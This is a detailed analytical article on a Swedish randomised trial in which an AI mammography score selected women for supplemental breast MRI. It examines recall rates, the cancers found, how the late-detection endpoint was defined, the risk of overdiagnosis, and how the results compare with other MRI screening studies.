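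This arrangement resembles everyday practice in Swedish screening, but it is not a strict test of how well MRI works. The readings were not independent, so they cannot show how often two radiologists would disagree. Both readers also knew that every woman scanned had a high AI score. That knowledge, together with an investigator's interest in the result, could have made them more willing to call women back. The main effects would be more false alarms and perhaps a few more cancers found that a less watchful reader would have missed. Healthy women could not have been added to the cancer count, because the trial counted a cancer only when a pathologist had confirmed it in tissue.

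### From a suspicion score to a diagnosis

Women with a suspicion score of 1 or 2 needed no further tests, and the hospital sent them a "healthy letter" (the registration's term). This was the outcome for 464 women, or 83% of those scanned.

The hospital called back the other 95 (17%) for a second-look ultrasound, in which a radiologist uses the MRI images to search a particular part of the breast. If the spot was visible on ultrasound, the radiologist used ultrasound to guide a biopsy. If it was not, women with a suspicion score of 4 or 5 were due to have a biopsy guided by MRI, and women with a score of 3 were due to have repeat MRI scans after 6, 12 and 24 months. A team from several specialties also discussed every woman with a score of 4 or 5, and the breast surgery department took over her care.

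Radiologists in many countries would monitor a spot with a score of 3, which is supposed to mean "probably benign". Swedish radiologists usually prefer to take a biopsy straight away, and the trial followed that practice where it could. In all, 71 women had a biopsy, 62 guided by ultrasound and nine by MRI.

The table combines the counts from Salim and colleagues with the predictive values. CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Score May Detect Missed Cancers After Negative Mammography* also lists the predictive values by suspicion score. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

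| Suspicion score | Women recalled | Cancer | Benign biopsy | Unresolved | Cancer among women recalled | Cancer among women with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 7 | 24 | 23 | 13.0% (6.2–25.1) | 22.6% (10.8–41.2) |
| 4 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 | 63.0% (42.8–79.4) | 65.4% (44.7–81.5) |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 85.7% (53.5–96.9) | 85.7% (53.5–96.9) |
| All | 95 | 36 | 35 | 24 | 37.9% (28.6–48.1) | 50.7% (39.0–62.3) |

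The scores sorted the women by risk, but at least 13% of findings scored 3, or "probably benign", turned out to be cancer. On a mammogram, that figure should be below 2%. Salim and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign that the two radiologists were not fully calibrated, and point out that the 2% standard is less well established for MRI.

If the hospital had recalled only women with a score of 4 or 5, it would have called back 41 women instead of 95, and 71% of those 41 would have had cancer. But the scans would have led to 29 cancer diagnoses instead of 36, or 52 per 1,000 scans instead of 64.

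The chance of cancer also varied with the shape of the finding. Of the 50 women whose main finding was a mass, meaning a distinct lump that took up contrast, 29 had cancer, compared with five of the 28 with a more diffuse area of contrast and two of the 11 with a tiny isolated spot. Diffuse areas were therefore a common source of false alarms, at least in the results available in 2024.

MRI found cancer less often in women whose normal breast tissue took up a lot of contrast. The detection rate was 34 per 1,000 scans in women with moderate or marked uptake, compared with 77 per 1,000 in those with minimal or mild uptake. Bright normal tissue might have hidden some tumours, but the lower rate is based on only five cancers and the difference could be due to chance.

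### The 36 cancers

Surgeons had operated on 35 of the 36 women by the time of the 2024 paper. The other woman was having drug treatment first. The tissue contained invasive cancer in 30 of the 35, usually with some cancer in situ, and only cancer in situ in the other five.

The largest tumour in each woman had a median size of 13 mm, and half of these tumours measured between 8 and 17 mm. Measurements on MRI were very similar, with a median of 12 mm. Salim and colleagues compare the 13 mm with the larger averages for screen-detected and interval cancers in the earlier Stockholm series. MRI probably found these cancers at a smaller size, but if the older figures are means, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a few very large tumours raise a mean much more than a median.

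Some of the cancers were far more extensive than the median. The total extent of cancer in the breast, including cancer in situ and the gaps between separate tumours, ranged from 7 to 85 mm and exceeded 20 mm in 13 women. One of these women had an invasive tumour of only 10 mm within an area of cancer 85 mm across. Another had several invasive tumours spread over 50 mm. Both women had lobular cancer, which often grows in thin lines instead of forming a lump and can be hard to see on a mammogram.

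Salim and colleagues describe the 13 cancers over 20 mm as stage 2 or higher. That is probably too pessimistic, because doctors base the size part of the stage on the largest invasive tumour, not the total extent. No more than about a quarter of the women had a single tumour larger than 17 mm, so at most nine could have had one larger than 20 mm.

Three of the 36 women (8%) had cancer in their lymph nodes, but surgeons had not removed any nodes from 14 of the 36. Among the 22 who had nodes removed, the share was 14%. The women without node surgery may well have had a low risk of spread, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

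Most of the cancers were types that tend to grow at a moderate pace. Pathologists graded 27 of the 35 tumours removed as medium-grade, five as high-grade and three as low-grade. Of the 36 cancers, 33 had hormone receptors, which makes hormone-blocking drugs an option, and the other three were triple-negative on biopsy. The small number of high-grade tumours fits the test on old mammograms, in which the AI score was weak for high-grade cancers. The growth rate also matters for overdiagnosis, since a slower tumour is more likely never to cause harm.

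At least a quarter of the women had a tumour larger than 15 mm, the size at which an invasive cancer normally counts as late detection in the trial. However, these tumours do not count towards the main outcome. According to Syfrah (2021), another copy of the registration, the researchers planned to exclude any cancer found at the first MRI.

### How many cancers the scans brought forward

Salim and colleagues also compare the 36 cancers with an estimate of how many would have been found without MRI. The 559 scanned women correspond to the top 6.9% of a screening population of about 8,100. At Swedish rates, that population would have about 57 cancers by the end of the next screening round: 16 interval cancers and 41 found by mammography. The 36 cancers are 63% of this total, and they present this as a sign that scanning a small share of women could find most future cancers early.

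This conclusion goes too far, because it assumes that all 36 cancers are among the 57. In the test on old mammograms, the top 8% of scores included only a third of the cancers diagnosed over the next three years. If the score did about as well in the trial, the 36 would include about 19 of the 57, and the other 17 or so would not have come to light by the next round. Many of those would presumably have appeared later, and a few perhaps never. Some of the excess could also be due to volunteers having a higher risk than other women.

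### Why a first scan finds large tumours

The MRI scans found large tumours as well as small ones because almost none of the women had had a breast MRI before (only 26 of the 559 reported one). Most had been having mammograms every two years, but a tumour that X-rays show poorly can grow unnoticed through several rounds of screening. The first MRI finds the tumours of this kind that have built up over the years.

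An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that in every 1,000 women, 10 tumours a year become large enough to show on MRI, and that each then goes unnoticed for four years until it causes symptoms or appears on a mammogram. A first MRI would find 40 tumours, 20 of which would have been detectable for more than two years. A second MRI two years later would find only the 20 that had become detectable since the first, and none of those would have been detectable for more than two years.

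Slow-growing tumours are overrepresented in a first round because they stay in this hidden stage longest. Salim and colleagues expect later rounds to find fewer cancers and fewer large ones. The trial cannot test this because it offered each woman only one screening scan. A health service that repeated the MRI should therefore not expect to find 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in every round.

### What the scans cost women without cancer

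The hospital scanned about 15 women for every cancer found. Strand's 2025 review names extra visits and false alarms as the main burdens of supplemental imaging on women. In the trial, 523 women had a scan and an injection of gadolinium contrast but did not receive a cancer diagnosis. The 2024 paper does not report the number of reactions to the injection or how anxious the women felt after the invitation or while waiting for results.

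Of these 523 women, 59 (11%) had to return for more tests. Biopsies showed benign findings in 35 of them, almost exactly one for each cancer. The other 24 had no biopsy because the radiologists could not find the spot again on ultrasound. In one of these women, who had a suspicion score of 4, an attempted MRI-guided biopsy also failed to locate it.

Of the recalled women, 37.9% had cancer, a high share for breast MRI. In DENSE, the Dutch trial in women with extremely dense breasts, the share was 17.4%. But the Stockholm radiologists raised more false alarms per 1,000 scans. They recalled 170 women per 1,000, of whom 106 were not diagnosed with cancer. DENSE found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, which implies that the Dutch radiologists recalled about 95 women per 1,000, of whom 78 did not have cancer.

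So a scan in the Stockholm trial was, if anything, more likely to cause a false alarm than one in DENSE. The predictive value was higher because more of the women had cancer. For each cancer found, the Stockholm trial recalled 1.6 women without a cancer diagnosis, compared with 4.7 in DENSE. A health service may care most about that ratio, while a woman deciding whether to have the scan needs to know that about one in nine women without a cancer diagnosis had to come back.

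The 24 unresolved cases leave some uncertainty about these figures. Three repeat scans each would mean 72 more MRI examinations, all presumably with contrast, and a wait of up to two years for an answer. Two of the women declined the repeat scans, so the maximum is 66.

Salim and colleagues classified the 24 cases as incomplete, not benign, and note that later diagnoses could raise the number of cancers. If these women had cancer as often as women with the same suspicion score who had a biopsy, there would be about six more cancers. The detection rate would rise from 64 to 75 per 1,000 scans, and the share of recalled women with cancer would rise from 38% to 44%. The true number is probably lower, because a spot that does not show up on ultrasound is less likely to be an invasive tumour.

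The last repeat scans should have taken place by about mid-2025. Neither Hall's nor Gudmundsson's report on the 2026 results gives the outcome for these women. Any cancers among them could also affect the trial's main outcome. Syfrah defines an MRI-detected cancer as one diagnosed within two months of the first scan, so a cancer found only at a repeat scan six months later would fall outside that definition and might count as late detection.

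## Late detection over 27 months, with and without the MRI

Over 27 months, the rate of late detection was 4.8 per 1,000 among women offered an MRI, less than a fifth of the 26.1 per 1,000 among those in ordinary screening. Hall takes these rates from the *Lancet* paper and the researchers' talk at the 2026 RSNA meeting. Gudmundsson, whose article is based on Karolinska's announcement, rounds them to 5 and 26. The rates probably represent only about 20 women with late detection, and the size of the gap depends partly on which cancers the researchers counted.

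### Which cancers count as late

A cancer counts as late if it is an interval cancer, has an invasive part larger than 15 mm, or has spread to the lymph nodes. Karolinska University Hospital's *Image Analysis With Artificial Intelligence to Increase Precision in Breast Cancer Screening*, a copy of the trial's registration, adds two rules. The cancer must be found within 27 months of the woman joining the trial, and cancers found by the initial mammogram or the trial's MRI do not count. The invented cases below show how this works.

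| Invented case | Late? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 9 mm invasive tumour, which the woman feels as a lump after 14 months | Yes | Interval cancer, whatever its size |
| 22 mm invasive tumour, found at the next mammogram | Yes | Larger than 15 mm |
| 12 mm invasive tumour with cancer in one lymph node, found at the next mammogram | Yes | Spread to a lymph node |
| 12 mm invasive tumour with clear lymph nodes, found at the next mammogram | No | Small and still confined to the breast |
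| 22 mm invasive tumour, found by the trial's MRI | No | Found by the MRI |

Sweden invites women to screening about every two years, so the next mammogram is due at around 24 months. The 27-month follow-up leaves three more months for the appointment and any biopsy. If the researchers had stopped at 24 months, they would have counted almost only interval cancers. They would have missed a tumour that grew to 30 mm without symptoms and then appeared on the next mammogram.

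However, the extra three months allow for only a short delay. If a woman postponed her next mammogram by four months, any cancer it found would fall outside the 27 months. The starting point also varies slightly between documents. In the registration, the 27 months start on the day a woman joined the trial. In the abstract of the 2024 paper by Salim and colleagues, they start at the initial screening, which came earlier because the hospital then had to invite the woman and obtain her consent. In one sentence of the paper's methods, they start "after diagnosis", which must be a mistake, since most of the women never had a diagnosis.

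The same paper gives the size limit as 15 mm in the abstract and introduction but as 2 cm in the description of outcomes. The registration, Hall and Gudmundsson all give 15 mm, so that is almost certainly the limit used for the 2026 result. The choice makes little difference, because it affects only tumours between 15 and 20 mm that a mammogram found at the next round and that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the trial can have had very few of those.

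The last women joined in April 2023, so their 27 months ended in July 2025. Strand reports that the researchers submitted the main results for publication on 13 April 2026. That left about nine months for cancers diagnosed in the final weeks of follow-up to appear in the hospital's records.

### How many women the rates represent

Neither Hall nor Gudmundsson gives the number of late detections, a confidence interval or the exact group of women analysed. The first two rows of this table come from the published accounts, and the other rows are calculated from the rates and group sizes.

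| | Offered MRI | Ordinary screening alone |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 663 | 652 |
| Reported late detections per 1,000 | 4.8 | 26.1 |
| Nearest whole number of women | 3 | 17 |
| Rate if all assigned women count | 4.5 | 26.1 |
| Approximate 95% interval for that rate | 1.5 to 13 | 16 to 41 |

The control group's reported rate of 26.1 per 1,000 matches 17 of 652 women. The MRI group's reported rate of 4.8 doesn't match a group of 663, where 3 women would give 4.5 and 4 would give 6.0, so the researchers must have divided by some other number. If they counted 3 women, the group had between 619 and 631.

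Subtracting the 36 women whose cancers the MRI found leaves 627, which is in that range. This subtraction is the most likely explanation, since the registration excludes those cancers from the outcome. If women had dropped out for ordinary reasons, such as moving abroad, the control group should have shrunk too. The researchers do not seem to have restricted the analysis to the 559 women who had the scan, because two late detections among them would be 3.6 per 1,000 and three would be 5.4. The 4.8 could also come from a statistical model rather than a simple fraction.

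The uncertainty about the denominator hardly affects the comparison. If all 663 women count, the risk of late detection in the MRI group was 0.17 times that in the control group; if 627 do, it was 0.18 times. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.6 in both cases, so the data are compatible with a reduction in risk of anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

Offering an MRI prevented about 21 late detections per 1,000 women, or one for every 47 women (interval roughly 30 to 120). Because 16% of the women assigned to MRI had no scan, the hospital carried out about 40 scans for each late detection prevented.

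Chance alone is a poor explanation for a split of 3 against 17. If the MRI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only two or three times in 1,000 trials of this size. Even if a few cases were miscounted, and the control group had 12 late detections instead of 17 or the MRI group had six instead of three, the difference would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It would no longer be significant with 11 in the control group or seven in the MRI group.

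### An effect close to the maximum

The trial is much less informative about the size of the benefit. Strand told Gudmundsson that the researchers had not expected such a dramatic effect, and the reconstructed numbers suggest that its size was partly due to luck.

The MRI group includes 104 women who were assigned to MRI but had no scan. At the control group's rate, these women alone would have had 2.7 late detections, and the whole MRI group had about three. If the offer made no difference to women who had no scan, then a single MRI would have prevented nearly all late detections over 27 months among the 559 women who had one, about 14 of the 14.6 expected at the control group's rate.

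MRI can't prevent every late detection, because a fast-growing tumour can start after the scan and cause symptoms within two years, and the scan misses some cancers. If MRI prevents 80% of late detections in the women who have it, the MRI group would average between five and six late detections, and a trial like this would record three or fewer about one time in five. In that case, the true effect of offering an MRI would be a threefold rather than fivefold reduction. Larger trials may well find a reduction of about threefold, which would still be a big effect.

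### Mostly a fall in interval cancers

Hall reports that interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000, while all late detection fell by 21.3 per 1,000. About nine-tenths of the benefit was therefore a reduction in interval cancers. For the fall to be that large, at least 13 of the 17 late detections in the control group must have been interval cancers, so at most four were large or node-positive tumours found at the next mammogram. With so few, the trial provides little evidence about whether the MRI leads to smaller tumours at the next screening round.

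With 627 or 663 women in the MRI group, no whole numbers of interval cancers produce the figure of 19.4, and the closest result is 19.8. But 15 interval cancers among the 652 control women and two among the 559 scanned women do give 19.4, and Hall describes the reduction as one in women "who had supplemental MRI". If the researchers calculated it this way, they left out the 104 women who had no scan, and randomisation does not fully protect that comparison from bias. The match is only weak evidence that they did, because it is one of several possible combinations. The reported rates for late detection do not have this problem.

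The control group also had more interval cancers than the earlier test of AISmartDensity would suggest. In that test, there were 41 interval cancers among the roughly 5,200 examinations with scores in the top 8%, or 8 per 1,000. The trial's control group had at least 13 among 652 women, or 20 per 1,000. At the older rate, there would have been about five, and 13 or more would be very unlikely by chance.

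Part of the gap may come from how the trial selected women. Its age adjustment favoured younger women, and the registered plan also required a masking score above the median. Both would tend to select women whose tumours are hard to see on a mammogram, and these women should have more interval cancers. The volunteers may also have been at higher risk than other women with similar scores.

The trial itself may have led to some cancers being counted as interval cancers. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as open label, so a woman in the control group knew she was not getting an MRI through the trial and might have been quicker to report a small change or paid for a private scan. Any cancer she found this way before her next mammogram would count as late, even at 8 mm. Without the trial, the next mammogram might have found the same tumour while it was still under 15 mm, and it would not have counted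 as late.

Women in the MRI group had a reason to do the opposite, because most of them received a letter saying that the scan showed nothing worrying. They might then wait longer to report a lump or skip their next mammogram, and a cancer could go undetected until after the 27 months. Both effects would make the MRI look more effective than it was.

They are unlikely to account for the whole difference. For that, 14 of the 17 control women would need to have cancers that counted only because of this extra vigilance. If five did, the comparison would be 12 against 3, still a fourfold reduction. Knowing how each interval cancer in the control group was found would help settle the question, as would knowing its size, since cancers found through vigilance should be small.

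As another check, the researchers could follow the 282 high-score women whom the hospital failed to invite. They can evidently follow women outside the trial, because Gudmundsson gives a late-detection rate for women with low scores, who were never randomised. The 282 women did not know about their scores, so the trial could not have made them more vigilant. With so few women the comparison would be rough, but an interval cancer rate near 8 per 1,000 would be a warning sign.

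### The cancers that the MRI found

The count of three late detections in the MRI group is too low to include the cancers that the trial's own scans found. Of the 36 women with those cancers, three already had cancer in their lymph nodes, which would account for all three late detections, and several more had large tumours. About nine of the tumours that surgeons removed measured 17 mm or more. Only five women had purely in situ cancer, so at least four of those nine tumours must have been invasive.

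The researchers therefore appear to have followed the registered rule and excluded these cancers. Neither Hall nor Gudmundsson states this. It is an inference from the numbers, and the denominator of about 627 also supports it.

The trial needed some rule of this kind. All 36 cancers were found after a normal mammogram and before the next one was due, so by the usual definition they were interval cancers. Counting them would have given the MRI group 39 late detections and made the scan look harmful because it had found cancers. But the rule goes further than it needed to, because it also exempts cancers found by MRI from the conditions on size and lymph nodes. No cancer in the control group gets that exemption.

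Suppose two women each have an 18 mm tumour when they join the trial. One has an MRI two months later, and her cancer does not count as a late detection. The other is in the control group and finds a lump after ten months, when the tumour measures 24 mm, so her cancer does count. The MRI has brought the diagnosis forward by eight months, which is a real gain. But the trial records one late detection against none, even though both tumours were over the size limit from the start.

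The next table shows the results if large or node-positive cancers found by the MRI are counted as late. The lower figure applies if only four of the nine large tumours were invasive and the three women with lymph node spread each had one of those four. The higher figure applies if all nine were invasive and none of the three women with spread had one of them.

| Cancers counted in the MRI group | Late detections, MRI group | Rate per 1,000 assigned | Risk relative to control group |
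|---|---|---|---|
| Only those found after the MRI | 3 | 4.5 | 0.17 |
| Plus 4 found by the MRI | 7 | 10.6 | 0.40 |
| Plus 12 found by the MRI | 15 | 22.6 | 0.87 |

The real number could be slightly higher still, because some of the other tumours may have measured 16 mm. So this rule could account for anything from a modest part of the fivefold difference to nearly all of it. No other weakness in the trial could change the result as much.

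There are still good reasons for the rule. The large tumours had reached their size before the women joined, so no scan in the trial could have found them when they were smaller. Random assignment should have put about as many of them in the control group, where nobody looked for them. Mammography had still not detected some of these when the 27 months ended, so they were never counted. Adding the large tumours to the MRI group's count alone would therefore bias the comparison against MRI. The researchers also seem to have set the rule before they had the results, since it appears in a version of the registration that still lists the trial as under way.

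Salim and colleagues argued in 2024 that the MRI was finding cancers early, citing the low share that had spread to the lymph nodes. They attributed the larger tumours to this being the first round of MRI. That explanation fits the view that these women benefited from being diagnosed sooner than they otherwise would have been, even if their cancers were not caught early. But the trial's main outcome cannot be used to test this, because it excludes cancers found by MRI, whatever their size.

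The rates therefore support a narrower claim than the headline suggests. After an MRI, few women had a cancer that was diagnosed between screening rounds or was already advanced at the next one. The rates do not show that five times fewer women ended up with a large tumour or cancer in their lymph nodes.

The trial collected the data for a more direct comparison. Its registered secondary outcomes include tumour size and lymph node spread for all breast cancers diagnosed within 27 months, including those found by MRI. Hall and Gudmundsson do not report these results. Even that comparison would be somewhat biased against MRI, because it would miss tumours still undetected in the control group. An MRI for every woman at the end of the trial would have revealed them. Several more years of follow-up would serve largely the same purpose, as long as the researchers counted every large or node-positive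 cancer from the day the women joined.

The MRI found 36 cancers and prevented about 14 late detections, so the main outcome captures only part of the scan's yield. Without the MRI, the other 22 or so cancers would presumably have been found as small tumours at the next mammogram, found after the 27 months, or never found.

The researchers could have counted any cancers found at the repeat scans of the 24 women with unresolved findings either as late or as found by MRI. If they counted them as late, there can have been no more than three. If they counted them as found by MRI, there could have been a few more, because a denominator between 619 and 631 means that they removed between 32 and 44 women, not necessarily 36.

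### One hospital and a group of volunteers

Running the trial at a single hospital could have made the difference between the groups larger than it would be elsewhere, because the same two radiologists read all the scans, and a hospital with less practised readers would find fewer of the hidden tumours. The single site could not by itself have created the difference, since both randomised groups had their mammograms there.

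Salim and colleagues caution that the results may apply only to programmes similar to Sweden's. The effect of MRI also depends on the screening interval. If women have a mammogram every year, fewer cancers have time to surface between rounds, so MRI can prevent fewer interval cancers. It could prevent more in a programme with a three-year interval.

The low consent rate cannot explain the difference between the groups either, but if the volunteers had more hidden cancer than other high-score women, the benefit per 1,000 would be smaller in routine use. In the data from the old mammograms, women in the top 8% of scores had about 18 late detections per 1,000 examinations over three years, compared with 26 in the trial's control group. If the MRI reduced the lower rate by the same proportion, a health service would have to offer it to about 67 women to avoid one late detection, instead of 47.

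Some of the researchers had a financial stake in the outcome. Хусаинов (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*, a Russian medical news report, notes that two of them co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. The Swedish Cancer Society, the Swedish breast cancer association, Region Stockholm and MedTechLabs funded the trial.

A conflict of interest matters most when an outcome depends on judgement, and this one depends on it very little. Pathologists measure tumours and examine lymph nodes, and whether a cancer appeared between rounds is a matter of dates. An independent committee also monitored the trial. The main judgement is whether a cancer found at a repeat scan counts as found by the MRI or during follow-up. Because the MRI group had only three late detections, a few such decisions could shrink the reduction from fivefold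 to threefold, but they could not eliminate it.

### What a single scan leaves open

The trial gave each woman only one screening MRI. Later scans would find fewer cancers, but they would not necessarily prevent fewer late detections.

In the earlier invented case of 1,000 women, 10 tumours a year become visible on MRI and each surfaces four years later. A first scan finds 40 tumours, of which 20 would have surfaced in the next two years and 20 in the two years after that. One scan would therefore protect the women for four years rather than two. A second scan after two years would find 20 more tumours, but none of them would have surfaced before the fifth year.

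If the tumours grow faster and take only a year from becoming visible to surfacing, a scan prevents the 10 late detections that would have occurred in the first year but none of those in the second. A health service would then have to scan these women every year to keep the rate of late detection down.

Real tumours include both kinds, and most of the cancers the trial's MRI found were medium-grade, which suggests that slower-growing ones were more common. The dates of the three late detections in the MRI group would give some idea of how long the protection lasts, but three cases are too few to set a screening interval. Setting one would take longer follow-up of the same women or a trial that repeats the MRI.

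## Whether earlier detection saves lives or adds overdiagnosis

Nobody knows yet whether the trial's MRI scans will prevent any deaths. The Karolinska researchers say longer follow-up is needed to find out, according to Gudmundsson. Strand writes more hopefully that finding missed cancers earlier could eventually improve women's prognosis and spare some of them more extensive treatment. Even if the scans do help some women, they may also have found cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

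### From a scan to a death avoided

An MRI saves a life only if every step in this table happens.

| Step | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| MRI finds a tumour that the mammogram missed | Direct: 36 women |
| Without the MRI, the diagnosis would have come later | Good for about 14 of the 36, based on the fall in late detection |
| The tumour is smaller, or has spread less, than it would have been | Indirect, because the main outcome appears to leave out cancers found by the MRI |
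| Treatment works better because it starts sooner | None so far |
| The woman does not die of the cancer | None so far |

Late detection is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of deaths from breast cancer because it happens sooner and more often. To link the two, Salim and colleagues cite randomised trials in which mammography reduced deaths from breast cancer. Those trials make a benefit from MRI plausible, but they don't show how large it would be. Earlier detection doesn't change whether some women survive, because their tumours spread before any scan can detect them or are still curable at 20 mm.

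Salim and colleagues also note that interval cancers have a relatively poor prognosis, so preventing them should be worth more than preventing an average late diagnosis. But MRI prevents only the interval cancers that are already visible months before they would cause symptoms. These probably grow more slowly than cancers that develop entirely between two screening rounds, and may be less deadly.

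Longer follow-up of these women is unlikely to settle the question, because the trial is too small. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five women whose cancer is detected late eventually dies of it, and that earlier diagnosis halves that risk. At the trial's rates, about 5.2 per 1,000 women in the control group and 3.1 per 1,000 in the MRI group would die of these cancers, or about three women compared with two. A trial would need roughly 14,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

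### Lead time and overdiagnosis

Lead time is the time between a diagnosis through screening and when the cancer would otherwise have been diagnosed. Without an MRI, a woman might feel a lump at 62 and die of the cancer at 68. If an MRI finds the tumour at 59 but she still dies at 68, she survives nine years after diagnosis instead of six, even though she lives no longer. Researchers therefore have to compare deaths among all the women in each group, not survival after diagnosis.

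Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The tumour may have stopped growing, or it may grow so slowly that the woman dies of something else first. An overdiagnosed tumour, unlike a false alarm, is a real cancer under the microscope, and nobody can tell which women have one. Most of these women will have surgery, and some will also have radiotherapy or years of hormone-blocking drugs, with no benefit.

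The trial's numbers leave room for both. MRI found 36 cancers among the 663 women assigned to it, or 54 per 1,000, while late detections fell by about 21 per 1,000. If each late detection prevented corresponds to one of the cancers that MRI found, 33 per 1,000 remain to be explained. (Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 11 to 54.)

Some of the 33 would have been small tumours at the next mammogram, and the test on old mammograms gives an idea of how many. In that test, the examinations with the top 8% of scores included 111 cancers found at the next round, of which 55 were large or had spread to the lymph nodes. The other 56 come to about 11 per 1,000 examinations. Women in the trial's control group had about 1.4 times as many late detections as high-scoring women in the old data, so the trial's figure could be closer to 15.

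| What would have happened without the MRI | Cancers per 1,000 women assigned to MRI |
|---|---|
| Late detection within 27 months | 21 |
| Small tumour found at the next mammogram | 11 to 15 |
| Diagnosis after 27 months, or never | 18 to 22 |
| All cancers found by the MRI | 54 |

The split within the third row matters most, but the trial's results so far can't show it. A simple model explains why. The middle estimate is that 34 of the 54 cancers would have come to light within 27 months. If every tumour comes to light 3.6 years after it becomes visible on MRI, 63% of those present at the scan will do so within 27 months. That matches 34 of 54, so there would be no overdiagnosis. If tumours take only 2.5 years, 90% will come to light within 27 months, so the 34 must come from about 38 tumours that would eventually come to light. The other 16, or 30% of the cancers found, would be overdiagnosed.

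The in situ cancers are obvious candidates for overdiagnosis, but there were only five among the 35 women who had surgery. Invasive tumours can also be overdiagnosed, particularly in older women.

### Why MRI found 64 per 1,000 when 29 were expected

In the old data, 29 per 1,000 women with top scores (confidence interval 24 to 35) had a cancer diagnosis within three years. MRI immediately found cancer in 64 per 1,000 of the women scanned (47 to 88). The intervals are far enough apart to rule out chance as the main reason for the difference.

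The women in the trial may have differed from those in the old test, because they were volunteers and may have been selected by different rules. The control group provides a check, since it consists of volunteers selected by the same rules as the women offered MRI. Late detections were 1.4 times as common in these women. If all cancers were too, the expected figure would rise from 29 to about 41, which would explain about a third of the gap. But the control group had only about 17 late detections, so the difference between the women could explain anything from none of the gap to nearly all of it.

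The remaining cancers must be ones that MRI found more than three years early, overdiagnosed ones, or a mix of both. A first round of MRI is likely to find cancers long before they would otherwise have been detected, but it also picks up any harmless tumours that have built up by then. A high yield is therefore likely whether or not there is much overdiagnosis.

### The claim that MRI found 63% of future cancers

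Salim and colleagues expected 57 cancers to be diagnosed in an underlying population of 8,101 women by the end of the next screening round. Without MRI, some of the 36 cancers it found would have been diagnosed after that round or never, so dividing 36 by 57 to get 63% does not give the share of the expected cancers that MRI found. On the estimates in the table above, only 21 to 24 of the 36 were among the expected cancers, or about 40% of the 57.

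The 2026 results allow a separate check. Gudmundsson reports just under 3 late detections per 1,000 women with low scores. Of the 8,101 women, 7,542 would have low scores, and at that rate they would have about 22 late detections. The 559 with high scores would have about 15 at the control group's rate. Even if MRI prevented all 15, total late detections would fall by about 40%.

The 40% figure also assumes that every high-scoring woman has the scan. At the trial's rates of consent and attendance, it would be about 12%. Salim and colleagues presented the 40% as an approximation until they could compare the two groups, but it is too high to estimate what the method would achieve.

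### Evidence on advanced cancer from other studies

Studies of MRI screening often report that a larger share of cancers are found at an early stage. That share can rise without any woman avoiding an advanced cancer. If 10 of 20 cancers are advanced and MRI finds another 20 at an early stage, the advanced share falls from 50% to 25%, but there are still 10 advanced cancers. A better measure is the number of advanced cancers per 1,000 women screened.

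Two randomised trials found benefits from MRI screening but did not show that it saves lives. According to *Fragmented ownership and multilevel barriers to breast MRI screening among high-risk women*, MRI roughly halved interval cancers in women with extremely dense breasts in the DENSE trial, and led to earlier-stage diagnoses in women with a family history of breast cancer in the FaMRIsc trial.

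In the *JAMA Network Open* study that AuntMinnie covered in November 2026, MRI found more early cancers in high-risk women but did not lower the rate of advanced ones. The researchers still advised women at elevated risk to discuss MRI with their doctors. In this field, high risk usually means an inherited mutation, certain benign breast changes or a lifetime risk above 20%. The Stockholm trial excluded women under surveillance for high risk and chose its participants by their mammograms, so the two groups probably overlapped little.

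The two results may be compatible. About nine-tenths of the Stockholm benefit came from fewer interval cancers, which count as late whatever their size. MRI could prevent many interval cancers while barely changing the number of advanced cancers.

*Supplemental Magnetic Resonance Imaging Plus Mammography Compared to Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Kerlikowske, 2023), an earlier American study, used registry data on 52,237 women aged 40 to 79. Adding MRI to mammography detected more early-stage and in situ cancers but did not reduce interval or advanced cancers. According to MDedge, the study compared 6,518 examinations that combined MRI and mammography with 65,180 that used mammography alone. The combination led to about 150 more false-positive recalls per 1,000 examinations.

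These women were not randomised, so the lack of a benefit is hard to interpret. Doctors tend to recommend MRI to women they are more worried about. If those women began with a higher risk of advanced cancer, MRI could have lowered it to the same level as everyone else's and still appeared to have no effect. Advanced cancers are also rare. At an assumed rate of 1 per 1,000, the 6,518 combined examinations would include only six or seven, too few to rule out a substantial reduction. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that all the extra early cancers would otherwise have become advanced.

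Even with randomisation, it can be difficult to show that finding more cancers at screening benefits women. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) reports on TOSYMA, a German trial of tomosynthesis in nearly 100,000 women aged 50 to 70. Tomosynthesis found a larger share of the cancers at the screening visit. The rate of invasive cancer in the two years after a normal result was 24% lower with tomosynthesis, but the difference was not statistically significant. ScreenTrustMRI has come closer to showing a benefit with far fewer women, because undetected cancer was much more common among its participants.

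Estimates of deaths prevented by MRI come from computer simulations. Tosteson (2026), in *Supplemental Breast MRI to Women with Extremely Dense Breasts*, describes one that used models from three groups. HealthDay's *MRI Supplemental to Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Averts Additional Breast Cancer Deaths* (2026) reports that tomosynthesis alone prevented 7.4 to 10.5 deaths per 1,000 average-risk women, and that adding MRI prevented more but also led to more unnecessary biopsy recommendations. Li, Greuter and colleagues, in *Cost-effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography*, also found fewer deaths with a shortened MRI scan, but caution that the result depends on the model's assumptions. Simulations like these estimate how many lives MRI would save given assumptions about how fast tumours grow and how much early treatment helps, but they can't test those assumptions.

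### What later MRI rounds find

The Stockholm trial has no second round, but DENSE ran one two years after its first. The detection rate fell from 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans to 5.8, and false alarms fell by about two-thirds. If the Stockholm rate fell in the same proportion, a second round would find about 23 cancers per 1,000 scans, down from 64 in the first.

A small Japanese programme had similar results. *Diffusion-Weighted Whole-Body Imaging with Background Body Signal Suppression (DWIBS)-Based Non-Contrast Breast MRI* covers 506 examinations with a type of MRI that needs no contrast injection. All six cancers were found at women's first examinations. The reported rate of 16.7 cancers per 1,000 first examinations implies about 360 first examinations and 147 repeats. At the same rate, the repeats would have found only two or three cancers, so finding none could be chance.

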